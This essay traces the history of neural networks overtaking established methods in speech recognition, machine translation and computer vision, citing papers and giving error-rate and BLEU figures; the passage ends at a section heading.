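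Networks were attractive mainly because they could use a window of frames. Mixtures work best when their inputs are unrelated, and neighbouring frames are closely related, so mixtures gain little from taking several frames together. Networks can handle related inputs, which partly fixes the problem that Wegmann and Gillick were still studying twenty years later.

Morgan, Wooters and colleagues (1990), in *Continuous speech recognition on the resource management database using connectionist probability estimation*, moved the hybrid from a German database to DARPA's Resource Management test. Cohen, Rumelhart and colleagues, in *Combining Neural Networks and Hidden Markov Models for Continuous Speech Recognition*, then built a version for speakers who were not in its training data. David Rumelhart, a Stanford psychologist, had co-written the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation. Researchers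 also saw early on that the network should take account of neighbouring phones, and *Multiple State Context Dependent Phonetic Modeling with MLP*, from the same period, reports that this cut word errors by 20% compared with the group's earlier hybrid.

### Bourlard's case for higher error rates

Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that judging research by whether it lowered the error rate was holding the field back by suppressing new ideas. Researchers had tuned the leading systems for years, until almost any change made them worse. He called this a local minimum, a point where every small step raises the error even if a much lower point exists further away. A sufficiently new approach would therefore almost always raise the error rate at first. His examples included successful projects that had begun by raising the error rate, in one case to 130%.

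Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) expanded the argument into a 27-page journal article with the same title. Mariani, Gauvain and Lamel (1996) published comments on it in the same issue.

A result from the hybrid researchers themselves fits the argument. Morgan, Ellis and colleagues, in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, a title that echoes Bourlard's, described a recogniser for news broadcasts that used an unusual description of sound, modelled on human hearing. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000) report in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* that a network using the unusual description got 39.4% of words wrong by itself, compared with 36.7% for one using a standard description. The researchers' existing network got 33.2% wrong alone. Combining it with the network using the unusual description reduced the error to 29.9%, while combining it with the standard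 one reduced it only to 31.1%. Choosing between the two descriptions by their separate scores would have meant discarding the one that was more useful in combination.

Bourlard helped found the rival approach, so he was not a neutral judge. His argument applies equally to new methods that will never work, since they start out worse too. It explains how a field could neglect a good method, but we need other evidence to tell whether speech recognition did.

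### The 1998 broadcast news contest

Hybrid systems did get funding and a fair test. A European research programme paid for SPRACH, a consortium that entered a hybrid in DARPA's 1998 contest for transcribing news broadcasts. Robinson and colleagues, who built the hybrid, later wrote that its error rate was some 30% higher than those of the best systems. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) lists scores that suggest a wider gap. SPRACH got 21.7% and 20.0% of words wrong on the two halves of the test, against 14.5% and 12.4% for IBM. Averaged over both halves, SPRACH made about 55% more errors than IBM and ranked seventh of nine groups.

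Robinson and colleagues attributed much of the gap to their system's lack of speaker adaptation. The standard technique for adjusting Gaussian curves to a new voice does not work on a neural network, and the alternatives for networks were less developed. So Gaussian mixture systems led partly because their adaptation methods had received more work, and partly because Gaussian mixtures really were easier to adapt.

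In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) trained networks with a single hidden layer on different amounts of news speech. Increasing the data and the number of weights together kept reducing errors, and Ellis and Morgan were surprised that such a simple system worked so well. But the gains from doubling both shrank at the largest sizes, so a bigger network might not have closed the gap.

Ellis's slides show how much computation this took. A network with 2,000 hidden units, trained on 37 hours of speech for four days, had an error rate of 38.6%. Doubling the units and the data gave 35.3% after seven days. Roughly doubling both again gave 31.6% after 21 days on special-purpose hardware, although this last network also had better training labels. Each step quadrupled the calculation and removed about a tenth of the errors. At that rate, closing a 55% gap with Gaussian mixtures would have taken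 about 300 times as much calculation, or some 17 years on the same machines, even if Gaussian mixtures had stopped improving. Given these results, a research director in 1999 had good reason to stay with them.

But this estimate assumes that the network keeps the same design, with one hidden layer and 54 phone categories as its outputs. Changing the design turned out to matter far more than making the network bigger.

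Around 1999, many speech researchers stopped using neural networks to score sounds and instead used them to produce extra inputs for a conventional Gaussian system. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012) write in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that researchers did this because they wanted to use the latest advances in hidden Markov systems without building replacement tools of their own. This is direct evidence of lock-in, because even people who believed in neural networks adapted them to the established tools. The change also gave neural networks a continuing use in speech recognition, and by the late 2000s groups were training such networks on more than 1,000 hours of speech.

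### From TIMIT to Switchboard

In 2006, Hinton and colleagues published a new way to train networks with many layers. Each layer first learns, without labels, to represent the patterns in the layer below. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network for the task. The first stage, called pre-training, gave backpropagation a much better starting point than random weights.

In 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton's *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* tested the method on TIMIT, a small set of recordings on which systems must identify phones instead of words. Their best network got 23.0% of phones wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result they listed. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) described the result as "only slightly superior" to the best rival system. Gaussian systems, the established method, could still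 catch up. Hinton and colleagues list one, trained discriminatively, with an error rate of 21.7% on the same test, compared with 22.4% for a six-layer network, though a later eight-layer network reached 20.7%. Researchers at Microsoft were encouraged to continue because the network and its rival made very different errors.

George Dahl, a student at Toronto, joined Microsoft as an intern in June 2010. He and his colleagues trained deep networks on 24 hours of recordings and tested them on spoken business searches such as "Denny's restaurant". A query counted as correct only if the system got every word right. On the test set, a discriminatively trained Gaussian system got 63.8% of queries correct and the deep network got 69.6%, a 16% reduction in errors. No system could have scored above 94%, because 6% of the queries contained words outside the vocabulary.

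Their results on a separate development set show which changes helped:

| System | Queries entirely correct |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, discriminatively trained | 65.5% |
| Network with one hidden layer, predicting phone states | 59.3% |
| Network with one hidden layer, predicting senones | 68.1% |
| Network with three hidden layers, predicting senones | 69.6% |
| Network with five hidden layers, predicting senones | 70.3% |
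| The same, with better training labels and further tuning | 71.7% |

A shallow network scored six points below the established system when it predicted phone states, but almost three points above it when it predicted senones. Adding four more layers raised the score by only another 2.2 points.

*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) then applied the method to Switchboard, a standard test of telephone conversations, with 309 hours of training data. Word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. Frank Seide had hoped for a reduction of 16% to 20%. He said in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011), an article published by Microsoft, that he tested the latest version every few hours during the 20-day training run and watched the improvement pass 30%.

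Here depth mattered much more. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 29.4%, worse than the Gaussian system's 27.4%. Adding neighbouring frames to its input reduced this to 25.7%, and a seven-layer network with about the same number of weights reached 19.6%. Better labels accounted for most of the remaining improvement.

The 27.4% baseline, however, was a fairly restricted system that processed each recording only once and did not adapt to speakers. The same researchers' best Gaussian system scored 18.6%, but it adapted to speakers, made several passes and was trained on more than six times as much speech. The network therefore barely improved on the group's best existing result, but it did so with far less data and a simpler procedure.

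Hinton and colleagues collected results from other groups:

| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian error | Deep network error | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Microsoft voice search (whole queries) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

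Deep networks improved on the Gaussian systems on every task, including Google's voice input, where the Gaussian system had more training data than the network. The gain was smallest on broadcast news, where IBM's Gaussian system was the most heavily tuned and already adapted thoroughly to each speaker.

### Why senones mattered, and why few people tried them

A label that names one of 9,304 senones can carry up to 13.2 bits of information, compared with at most 5.8 for one of 54 phones. The network therefore learns more from each frame, including how neighbouring phones alter a sound. Predicting senones also lets the system use the detailed chains that the incumbent's developers had worked out over many years.

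Seide told Chang that researchers had commonly assumed that hundreds or thousands of senones were too many for a neural network to model accurately. One reason was that Robinson and colleagues had found in experiments that their networks worked best with fewer states than a conventional system used. Another was the size of the network required. Each output needs a connection to every unit in the last hidden layer, so giving SPRACH's 8,000-unit network 9,304 outputs would have increased the number of weights from about 2.5 million to about 76 million.

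To save computation, some 1990s groups used one network to estimate the probability of a phone and others to estimate the probability of its context given the phone, then multiplied the results. The SPRACH system used this method to model 676 context-dependent phones. Dahl and colleagues write that such hybrids beat Gaussian systems on some tasks, but only slightly. Yu, Seide and Li (2012) add that the early networks had only one or two hidden layers.

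The belief that there were too many senones thus came from experiments with small networks, and it persisted after networks had grown. With the 761 senones in the voice search system, the extra computation was modest even for a small network.

### A cheap replacement

The new networks replaced only part of the old system. Dahl and colleagues first trained a conventional Gaussian recogniser and used it to label every frame of the training data with a senone. They then trained the network to predict these labels and replaced the Gaussian mixtures with it. They kept the hidden Markov model, the pronunciation dictionary and the language model.

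Even the software hardly changed. The team adapted HTK, a widely used speech toolkit, by representing each senone as a single bell curve, so that the old code looked up the network's score. Without a GPU, a five-layer network needed 0.67 seconds to process one second of speech, compared with 0.54 for the Gaussian system. The hybrid researchers of the 1990s had a harder time because they also developed their own search software and their own methods for adapting to speakers.

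Deep networks also benefited directly from decades of work tuning the older Gaussian systems. Hinton and colleagues found that the better the Gaussian system that supplied the training labels, the better the network performed.

By June 2014, deep networks were a central component of nearly all the best speech recognition systems, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Maas, Qi et al., 2014). The approach was first demonstrated in 1989, matched the established methods in 2009 and had displaced them by 2014.

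The date when neural networks matched hidden Markov systems is debatable. Tony Robinson pioneered the use of recurrent networks, which take their own earlier output as input, for speech in the 1990s. In the 2009 TIMIT comparison, they have an error rate of 26.1%, against 27.3% for a standard hidden Markov system. If small wins like this count, parity came in the 1990s, and neural networks took almost twenty more years to displace the older method. But the hybrids of the 1990s lost clearly in the large contests, so 2009 is the more useful date.

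### Two explanations for the delay

Commercial recognisers went without neural networks for so long because "it all came down to performance," Dong Yu of Microsoft told Chang. He said neural networks looked promising until discriminative training put Gaussian systems ahead on large vocabularies. The 1998 contest supports this, since the hybrid made far more errors than the leaders.

Yu explains why researchers left neural networks, but not why nobody had found the better version sooner. Deng and colleagues answer that question by listing what the early networks lacked. The new networks were deeper, which sensible starting weights and much faster hardware made practical, and they had many more outputs, one for each senone.

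Only some of these had to come from outside the field. Hardware was one of them, and it mattered a great deal. Dahl and colleagues needed about four days to train their best system with a GPU, and estimated that it would take three months without one. Gaussian models were easy to train on a cluster of ordinary computers, but nobody had a good way to spread neural network training over many machines, so the computers that laboratories already owned favoured the established method.

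Finding good starting weights required a simpler idea than people first thought. Deng and colleagues report that pre-training turned out to be unnecessary with plenty of labelled data, because random weights work if their scale is right. Another idea was to predict senones, which researchers had been using in Gaussian systems since the early 1990s.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that 1998 hardware could have trained Dahl's network with one hidden layer and 761 outputs, which beat a discriminatively trained Gaussian system in 2010. The network had about 2.4 million weights, nearly the same as SPRACH's largest network. Training it took about 12 passes over 24 hours of speech, or roughly 2.5 × 10^14 weight updates. SPRACH's 21-day run took about 10^15, so the same machines would have needed less than a week for Dahl's network.

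But the Switchboard result was far out of reach. That network had 45 million weights and was trained on 309 hours of data, so a single pass through the data required about five times as many updates as SPRACH's whole training run.

This suggests that a modest win for neural networks was possible perhaps ten years before it happened, but the dramatic one required GPUs. Even the modest win is uncertain, because the voice search incumbent lacked the speaker adaptation that helped the 1998 leaders, and IBM's deep network made only 7% fewer errors than a fully adapted system. A shallow senone network might well have lost the 1998 contest too, though probably by much less than 55%.

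The people giving these explanations also built the winning systems, so they may tend to see their own contributions as the missing pieces. Deng and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain they were at the time. Training was so slow, even on GPUs, that nobody could run enough experiments to find out which parts of the original recipe mattered, and many of its details were intuitive guesses.

### End-to-end systems and error rates today

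The deep networks of 2011 still needed a hidden Markov model, a pronunciation dictionary, a separate language model and an older recogniser to label their data. Researchers have since removed these parts too. An end-to-end system is a single network that learns to turn audio directly into letters or pieces of words, and learns on its own which part of the recording matches which part of the text. Most leading recognisers now work this way, and many are transformers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022.

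In 2011, the best deep network got 16.1% of words wrong on the easier of the two main Switchboard test sets. By around 2023, good systems got 5.8% wrong on telephone calls between strangers, according to Jurafsky and Martin, which is close to the 4% the older survey gave for human listeners. On clearly read audiobooks, machines have little room left to improve.

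## Machine translation before and after neural models

Speech researchers replaced one part of their recognisers with a neural network and kept the rest. Translation researchers tried the same approach from 2006, with some success, but in the mid-2010s the field switched to a single network that handled the entire translation. Researchers had built small versions of this design in 1997.

### Phrase-based translation

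For roughly a decade before that change, most leading systems were phrase-based. Engineers built them from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with human translations. Forcada (2017), in *Making sense of neural machine translation*, explains that a program first estimates which words correspond in each pair of sentences, then collects matching pairs of short word sequences. Researchers call these sequences phrases, though many are not grammatical units. A phrase table lists each pair with a probability based on how often the two phrases occur together.

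Two other models help the system choose between possible translations. An n-gram language model, the kind that speech recognisers used, estimates how probable the output is as a sentence of the target language. A reordering model scores changes in word order. Philipp Koehn, who helped create the phrase-based method, gives the formula that combines these scores in a draft textbook chapter, *Neural Machine Translation* (2017):

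score(x) = λ₁h₁(x) + λ₂h₂(x) + …

Here x is a possible translation, each h is one model's score for it, and each λ is a weight.

Suppose a system has to translate the German sentence "heute ist das Haus groß", which means "today the house is big" but puts "ist" (is) before "das Haus" (the house). In this invented example, the phrase table gives probabilities of 0.8 for "heute" as "today", 0.8 for "ist" as "is", 0.5 for "das Haus" as "the house" and 0.5 for "groß" as "big". Their product is 0.16. Systems add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, which here gives about −0.8 in base 10.

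A simple reordering model counts how many words the system jumps over as it moves around the German sentence. To produce "today the house is big", it skips one word, goes back three and then skips two, for a total of six words. Suppose the weights are 1 for the phrase table, 0.5 for the language model and −0.1 for each word jumped.

| Possible translation | Phrase table | Language model | Words jumped | Score |
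|---|---|---|---|---|
| today is the house big | −0.8 | −14.0 | 0 | −7.8 |
| today the house is big | −0.8 | −11.0 | 6 | −6.9 |
| today the house is large | −1.0 | −11.2 | 6 | −7.2 |

"Today the house is big" wins because its better English outweighs the penalty for moving words. If the penalty were 0.3 for each word jumped, this sentence would score −8.1, and the system would choose "today is the house big". Engineers therefore have a program search for the weights that give the highest BLEU score on a set of sentences reserved for this purpose, a step called tuning.

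*Recurrent Continuous Translation Models* (Kalchbrenner and Blunsom, 2013) points out that phrase tables treat phrases with different words as unrelated, so a thousand examples of "the big house" don't help the system translate "the large house". Longer phrases capture more context, but each one is rarer, and the system soon has too few examples.

### A decade of additions

Phrase-based translation improved mainly because researchers kept adding to it. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025), a retrospective on the field's annual contest, which began as a workshop in 2005, charts the main advances between 2003 and 2013. Hierarchical models allowed phrases with gaps in them, so a system could learn that French wraps "ne … pas" around a verb. Lexicalised reordering learned which particular phrases tend to move. Syntax-based systems used grammatical analyses of sentences. Better ways of tuning the weights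 let engineers combine many more scores.

The language models also grew much larger. One in the 2014 contest was trained on 975 billion words and word pieces of English web text, compared with 8 billion for GPT-2, a neural language model from 2019. An n-gram model is trained just by counting word sequences, so it could use far more text than a neural network could at the time.

Much of this work was available in Moses, a free toolkit that Koehn and others released in 2007. A newcomer could download it, add separate free programs for matching words and counting n-grams, and have a respectable system. Koehn writes that the field has long held the ideal that a graduate student should be able to take part in the contest. Moses served that ideal well, but it also made phrase-based translation the natural starting point for new students. Even the researchers who built the first neural systems with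 attention, described below, prepared their text with a Moses script and compared their results with those of Moses.

Many of these additions were useful only to people who kept using the phrase-based method. A better reordering model, for example, does not help a system without a phrase table. But any method that learned from examples could use the parallel texts and yearly test sets, and neural networks later did.

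### The neural translators of 1997

Researchers built the first neural translators before phrase-based translation was developed in 2002 and 2003, so these early systems were not initially outperformed by a method that had already been tuned for a decade.

*Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation* (Forcada and Ñeco, 1997) described a network that encoded a sentence as a set of numbers and then decoded those numbers into a sentence in another language. Researchers now call this design an encoder-decoder. The 1997 network learned only simple translation tasks.

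In *A connectionist approach to machine translation*, Castano and Casacuberta (1997) complained that preparing training data for earlier neural translators took a great deal of human effort. Their own network learned directly from pairs of sentences. With Enrique Vidal, they then compared it with finite-state models in *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models* (1997). The task was to translate descriptions of simple pictures, such as "a medium light square and a light circle touch a circle", between Spanish and English. The vocabulary was about 30 words in each language.

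Their design was less like a modern encoder-decoder than Forcada and Ñeco's. A single recurrent network read the Spanish words through a sliding window and produced English words until it signalled the end of the sentence. They compared it with a finite-state model, which moves between a fixed set of states and outputs words as it reads the input. The harder task in the table also included sentences about adding and removing objects.

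| Task (Spanish to English) | Training pairs | Best finite-state model: sentences entirely correct | Neural network: sentences entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple descriptions | 500 | 18.9% | 86.7% |
| Simple descriptions | 1,500 | 58.7% | 97.9% |
| Harder task | 500 | 1.1% | 53.1% |
| Harder task | 3,000 | 48.7% | 98.4% |

The network did better in every comparison and needed far fewer examples. But it took days or weeks to train on a language of 30 words, whereas the finite-state model took minutes.

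Koehn calls both 1997 designs strikingly similar to the neural systems of 2017. He writes that they needed far more computation than the computers of the time could provide, so the idea "was abandoned for almost two decades". Some of the people who had proposed it, who were among its few advocates, also moved to other methods. Ten years later, in *Learning Finite-State Models for Machine Translation*, Casacuberta and Vidal (2007) concluded that the more statistical systems tended to do best as tasks became harder and training data scarcer. In *Phrase-based finite state models*, González and Casacuberta called phrase-based models "the reference to follow" for building a competitive system. Speech researchers had made a similar shift toward their field's established system, using their networks to produce its inputs.

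The later encoder-decoders were probably a reinvention. Forcada himself describes them as "coincidentally similar" to his 1997 design.

### Neural parts inside statistical systems

Neural networks returned to translation as components of statistical systems. In 2006, Holger Schwenk and colleagues used a neural language model for rescoring, in which the statistical system proposes a list of candidate translations, often 1,000 for each sentence, and the network helps to pick the best. A neural language model can learn that "big" and "large" are used in similar ways, which n-gram counts cannot capture.

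Koehn writes that this brought large improvements in public contests, but that other groups were slow to adopt it, mainly because of the computation it required. Many groups also lacked GPUs or experience with them. The lack of experience is closer to lock-in than to a hardware limit. Groups could have bought GPUs and learned to program them, but their existing skills and machines suited phrase-based systems.

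Costa-jussà (2018), in *From Feature to Paradigm*, traces how networks then spread to the other parts of the statistical system, which matched words, scored phrases and chose word order. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), for example, presented an encoder-decoder that could in principle translate on its own, but used it to score pairs in the phrase table. This alone raised BLEU only from 33.3 to about 33.9 on an English-to-French test. Adding a neural language model and a penalty for unknown words brought it to 34.5.

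These hybrids did more to strengthen the established method than to displace it. Each one improved a phrase-based system and so raised the score that a fully neural system would have to beat.

### One network for the whole sentence

Kalchbrenner and Blunsom built a network that modelled the translation of whole sentences without a phrase table. They trained it on 144,953 sentence pairs, which was small by the standards of the contest. When they used it to rescore candidate translations, it matched cdec, a leading statistical system, though a statistical system still had to propose the candidates. Their version used only two scores, the network's probability and a term for sentence length, whereas cdec used twelve.

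*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) replaced the entire statistical system with two recurrent networks. The first read an English sentence and turned it into 8,000 numbers, and the second produced French from those numbers, one word at a time. Both used long short-term memory (LSTM) units, designed in 1997 to help networks retain information over long sequences.

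Having the network read the English words in reverse order raised the score of a single system from 26.2 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues thought this made training easier by putting the first English words close to the first French ones.

The other important system of 2014 fixed a weakness in this design. An encoder-decoder has to squeeze every sentence, however long, into the same number of numbers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the network look back at the source sentence while it was writing. Their encoder stores a set of numbers h for each source word. Before writing each output word i, the decoder computes

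c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

where α_ij is the weight given to source word j, and the weights for each output word add up to 1. The network learns how to set the weights during training. This mechanism is called attention.

For example, "the man" becomes "l'homme" in French, but "the" alone could be "le", "la", "les" or "l'". If the weights for the first output word are 0.6 on "the" and 0.4 on "man", c contains information about both words, and the network can output "l'". A phrase table could store "the man" as a unit, but attention can link any two words in the sentence, even if far apart.

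Both groups used the same English-to-French test from the 2014 contest:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder without attention (Bahdanau and colleagues) | 17.8 |
| The same with attention | 26.8 |
| The same with attention, trained for longer | 28.5 |
| One LSTM system, reversed input (Sutskever and colleagues) | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline (Moses) | 33.3 |
| Five LSTM systems combined | 34.8 |
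| Phrase-based baseline, rescored by the five LSTM systems | 36.5 |
| Best entry in the 2014 contest | 37.0 |

A combination of neural systems therefore beat a standard phrase-based system but not the best one. Much of the remaining gap came from vocabulary. Bahdanau and colleagues' network used only the 30,000 most common words of each language and replaced all others with a single "unknown" symbol. On sentences without unknown words, it scored 36.2 against 35.6 for Moses, although Moses was also trained on 418 million extra words of French.

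The phrase-based system often produced good translations but ranked worse ones above them. Sutskever and colleagues estimated that always picking the best of its 1,000 candidates for each sentence would have scored about 45.

Training one of the five LSTM systems took about ten days on eight GPUs. Its published dimensions imply roughly 4 × 10^17 weight updates, some 50,000 times as many as Castaño and colleagues' largest network probably needed. It would have taken about 20 years to train on the special-purpose hardware that the SPRACH speech researchers used in the late 1990s. Koehn helped build the method used in the intervening years, so he might be expected to favour a hardware explanation, but the arithmetic supports him for the 1990s. The support is much weaker for 2008 or 2010, when GPUs were available and the researchers who had them were mostly working on other problems.

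### From one entry to nearly all of them

Only one purely neural system entered the 2015 contest, and according to Koehn it was competitive but statistical systems beat it. In 2016 a neural system won for almost every pair of languages, and in 2017 almost all entries were neural.

Rico Sennrich's 2016 lecture slides, *Neural Machine Translation*, give the clearest picture of the change. Sennrich, then at the University of Edinburgh, scored the university's English-to-German systems from four successive years on the same test set, the news stories from the 2013 contest. Because Edinburgh had no neural system in the 2015 series, he used the University of Montreal's.

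| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

The phrase-based systems gained only 1.2 points in three years. The syntax-based ones gained 2.7, nearly all of it by 2015, so statistical translation was still improving slowly. The neural score went from 3.1 points below the best statistical system to 2.6 points above it in one year. The equivalent in years of earlier progress depends on which statistical series one extends. The neural increase of 5.8 points is also between systems from two universities, so it may reflect Edinburgh's skill as well as a better method.

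Two refinements explain much of the improvement. Byte pair encoding splits rare words into common pieces, so a network can spell out a name it has never seen. Back-translation lets neural systems train on text that has no translation, as n-gram language models had always done. For example, a system translates German text into English, and the resulting pairs become extra training data for translation from English to German. Neither idea depended on new hardware, so part of the neural systems' deficit in 2015 came from insufficient tuning.

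One of Sennrich's examples shows the difference in quality. In a German sentence about online life, the verb for "doubled" comes at the end. Edinburgh's phrase-based system produced "Our digital lives are lively, strong, and to be successful, doubled". Its neural system produced "Our digital lives have doubled the need to appear strong, lifelike and successful". "Lifelike" should have been "fun-loving", but the neural sentence has the right structure.

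Neural systems also made new kinds of mistake. In another sentence, about the US central bank, Edinburgh's neural system turned officials of "the Fed" into "FedEx officials".

Google switched to neural translation in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) explains why companies had held back from using it. Neural systems were slow to train, which limited experiments, and slow to run. They handled rare words badly and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. Google's new system used eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers, split words into pieces, and ran on TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks.

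Human raters compared Google's neural system with its phrase-based system on translations between English and French, Spanish and Chinese. The neural system made 60% fewer errors on average. The raters saw only isolated, simple sentences, so the gain on ordinary documents may have been smaller. Still, the phrase-based system was Google's working product, which is harder to beat than a toolkit with default settings.

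Neural translation also did better in a more detailed human evaluation. In *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017), annotators marked individual errors in the output of three systems, and the neural system made 54% fewer than the plain phrase-based one.

### How much data neural translation needed

Hardware is one possible reason for the long wait. Another is that neural systems needed more parallel text than researchers had, though two studies disagree about how much they needed.

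Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained phrase-based and neural systems to translate from English to Spanish. They started with 1/1,024 of their data and doubled the amount until they had used all of it.

| English words of training data | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

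Over the first six doublings of the training data, the neural system gained about 4 points per doubling and the phrase-based system about 1.4. The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words. This is the crossing-curves pattern with data in place of compute. Adding a language model trained on two billion words raised the phrase-based system's score on the full data to 30.4, still below the neural system's score.

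Neural systems trained on little data, or the wrong kind, could produce fluent translations that were completely wrong. Koehn and Knowles gave the German for "Look around you" to a neural system trained only on translations of the Koran, and got "Take heed of your own souls". A phrase-based system in the same situation usually left words untranslated, so readers could at least see that something was wrong.

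In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) suspected that the neural systems had done badly because researchers had used settings meant for large datasets. They trained German-to-English systems on transcripts of TED talks, starting from settings much like Koehn and Knowles's and changing them step by step.

| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
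|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, starting settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + newer network design and training methods | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + smaller vocabulary of word pieces | 12.1 | – |
| + smaller training batches | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + more dropout | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| + other tuning | 16.6 | 32.8 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise a small dataset. With all the changes, the neural system narrowly outscored the phrase-based one even with 100,000 words of training data, about the length of one long novel. The same settings also worked on Korean-to-English, where the neural system scored 10.4 and the phrase-based one scored 6.6.

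Sennrich and Zhang say the earlier study found that neural systems overtook phrase-based ones at 100 million words of training data, but Koehn and Knowles's own figure is about 15 million. With better tuning, neural systems overtook phrase-based ones at a tiny fraction of either amount. Most of their apparent need for data therefore came from inadequate tuning, at least for these languages and kinds of text.

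This helps explain why a neglected method stays neglected. Someone who tried neural translation in 2008 on a few million words, with reasonable settings, could have got a very poor score and sensibly gone back to Moses. A neural system might still have lost in 2005, though, because several of the improvements, such as dropout and better network designs, were not invented until the 2010s.

A shortage of parallel text was probably not the main obstacle for the large European languages. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, was the test material for the first contest workshop in 2005. By 2014 its English-French part had 61 million words, about four times as many as Koehn and Knowles's neural system needed to catch up with statistical translation.

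### Gradual or sudden?

Neural translation was first demonstrated in 1997, reached parity with statistical systems in 2015 and displaced them in 2017. Parity could also be dated to 2014, when Sutskever and colleagues beat a phrase-based baseline, but the best statistical entry was still ahead. Displacement could be dated to 2016, when neural systems won most of the contest. Either change moves a date by only one year, which matters little compared with the 18 years between first demonstration and parity.

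Researchers have described the change in opposite ways. In the review *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Stahlberg calls it a "radical and sudden departure" from many earlier lines of research. In his 2025 retrospective, Koehn calls the development of neural translation "a gradual evolution". He traces it from neural n-gram language models, which contest entrants had used since 2011, through recurrent language models and encoder-decoders with attention, to the transformer, which keeps the attention and drops the recurrent network.

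Both descriptions are reasonable. The ideas developed step by step, and a researcher who followed neural language models would have seen most of the steps. But most of what people had built in phrase tables and reordering models became obsolete within about two years. Koehn himself wrote in 2017 that the entire field "went neural" within a year or two.

The transformer was originally a translation system, and its inventors tested it on sentences from the 2014 contest. Large language models, mostly transformers trained on huge amounts of general text, first became a serious alternative to dedicated translation systems in the 2023 contest. By November 2025, according to Koehn, they accounted for "essentially all submissions". That change also took about two years, but it was smaller because the new systems kept the transformer and mainly changed its training data.

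## Computer vision before and after AlexNet

Until 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs relied on measurements designed by hand and learned only the last step from examples. That year a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet after its main developer, Alex Krizhevsky, won the ImageNet contest by learning every step from the pixels. Vision researchers took longer to reach that point than speech or translation researchers, about 23 years from the first demonstration of this approach, but then switched almost at once.

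### Hand-designed features

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of brightness values, and nearly all of them change if the light fades or the camera moves a little. Vision researchers therefore devised descriptors, lists of numbers that stay much the same under such changes. The two standard descriptors were SIFT, from around 2000, and HOG, from 2005. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, credit them with much of the previous decade's progress.

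To compute HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), a program measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction. It divides the picture into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and, for each cell, adds up the strength of these changes in each of nine directions. It then rescales the totals against those of neighbouring cells, so a dim picture of a bicycle gives nearly the same numbers as a bright one. SIFT does something similar on small patches, using 16 cells and eight directions, which gives 128 numbers per patch.

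A photograph contains thousands of such patches, but a classifier takes a single list of numbers of fixed length, so the next step was to pool them. The simplest method sorts the patches from many pictures into typical kinds, called visual words, and counts how many of each kind a new picture contains. Counting separately in different regions of the picture preserves some information about its layout. A system from the University of Amsterdam used three kinds of SIFT, 4,000 words for each and 30 regions, so it described each candidate object with 3 × 4,000 × 30 = 360,000 numbers.

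Fisher vectors keep more information than counts do. They start from a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves that speech recognisers also used. The mixture is fitted to patches from many pictures. For each curve, the program records how far this picture's patches lie from the centre on average, and how much more or less they vary than usual. With 256 curves and descriptors shortened to 64 numbers, the Fisher vector has 256 × 64 × 2 = 32,768 numbers. Two pictures with equally many leaf-like patches have the same count, but their Fisher vectors differ if the leaves in one are consistently more jagged.

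Finally, a linear classifier multiplied each number by a weight and added the results to get a score for each category. Most groups used a support vector machine, which picks the weights that leave the widest gap between examples of a category and everything else. In a lecture, LeCun (2009), who had developed convolutional networks, called this the traditional "shallow" architecture, because the classifier was the only part that learned.

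Finding an object and drawing a box around it is harder than naming it, and the deformable part model was the leading tool for it. The model combined a coarse HOG template for the whole object with finer templates for parts, such as a bicycle's wheels. A part could move from its usual place, but the model subtracted a penalty for the move. If a wheel template scores 0.4 where the wheel normally is and 1.5 a few pixels away, and the penalty for moving that far is 0.3, the model uses the second position and adds 1.2 to the bicycle's score.

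### Learning the features instead

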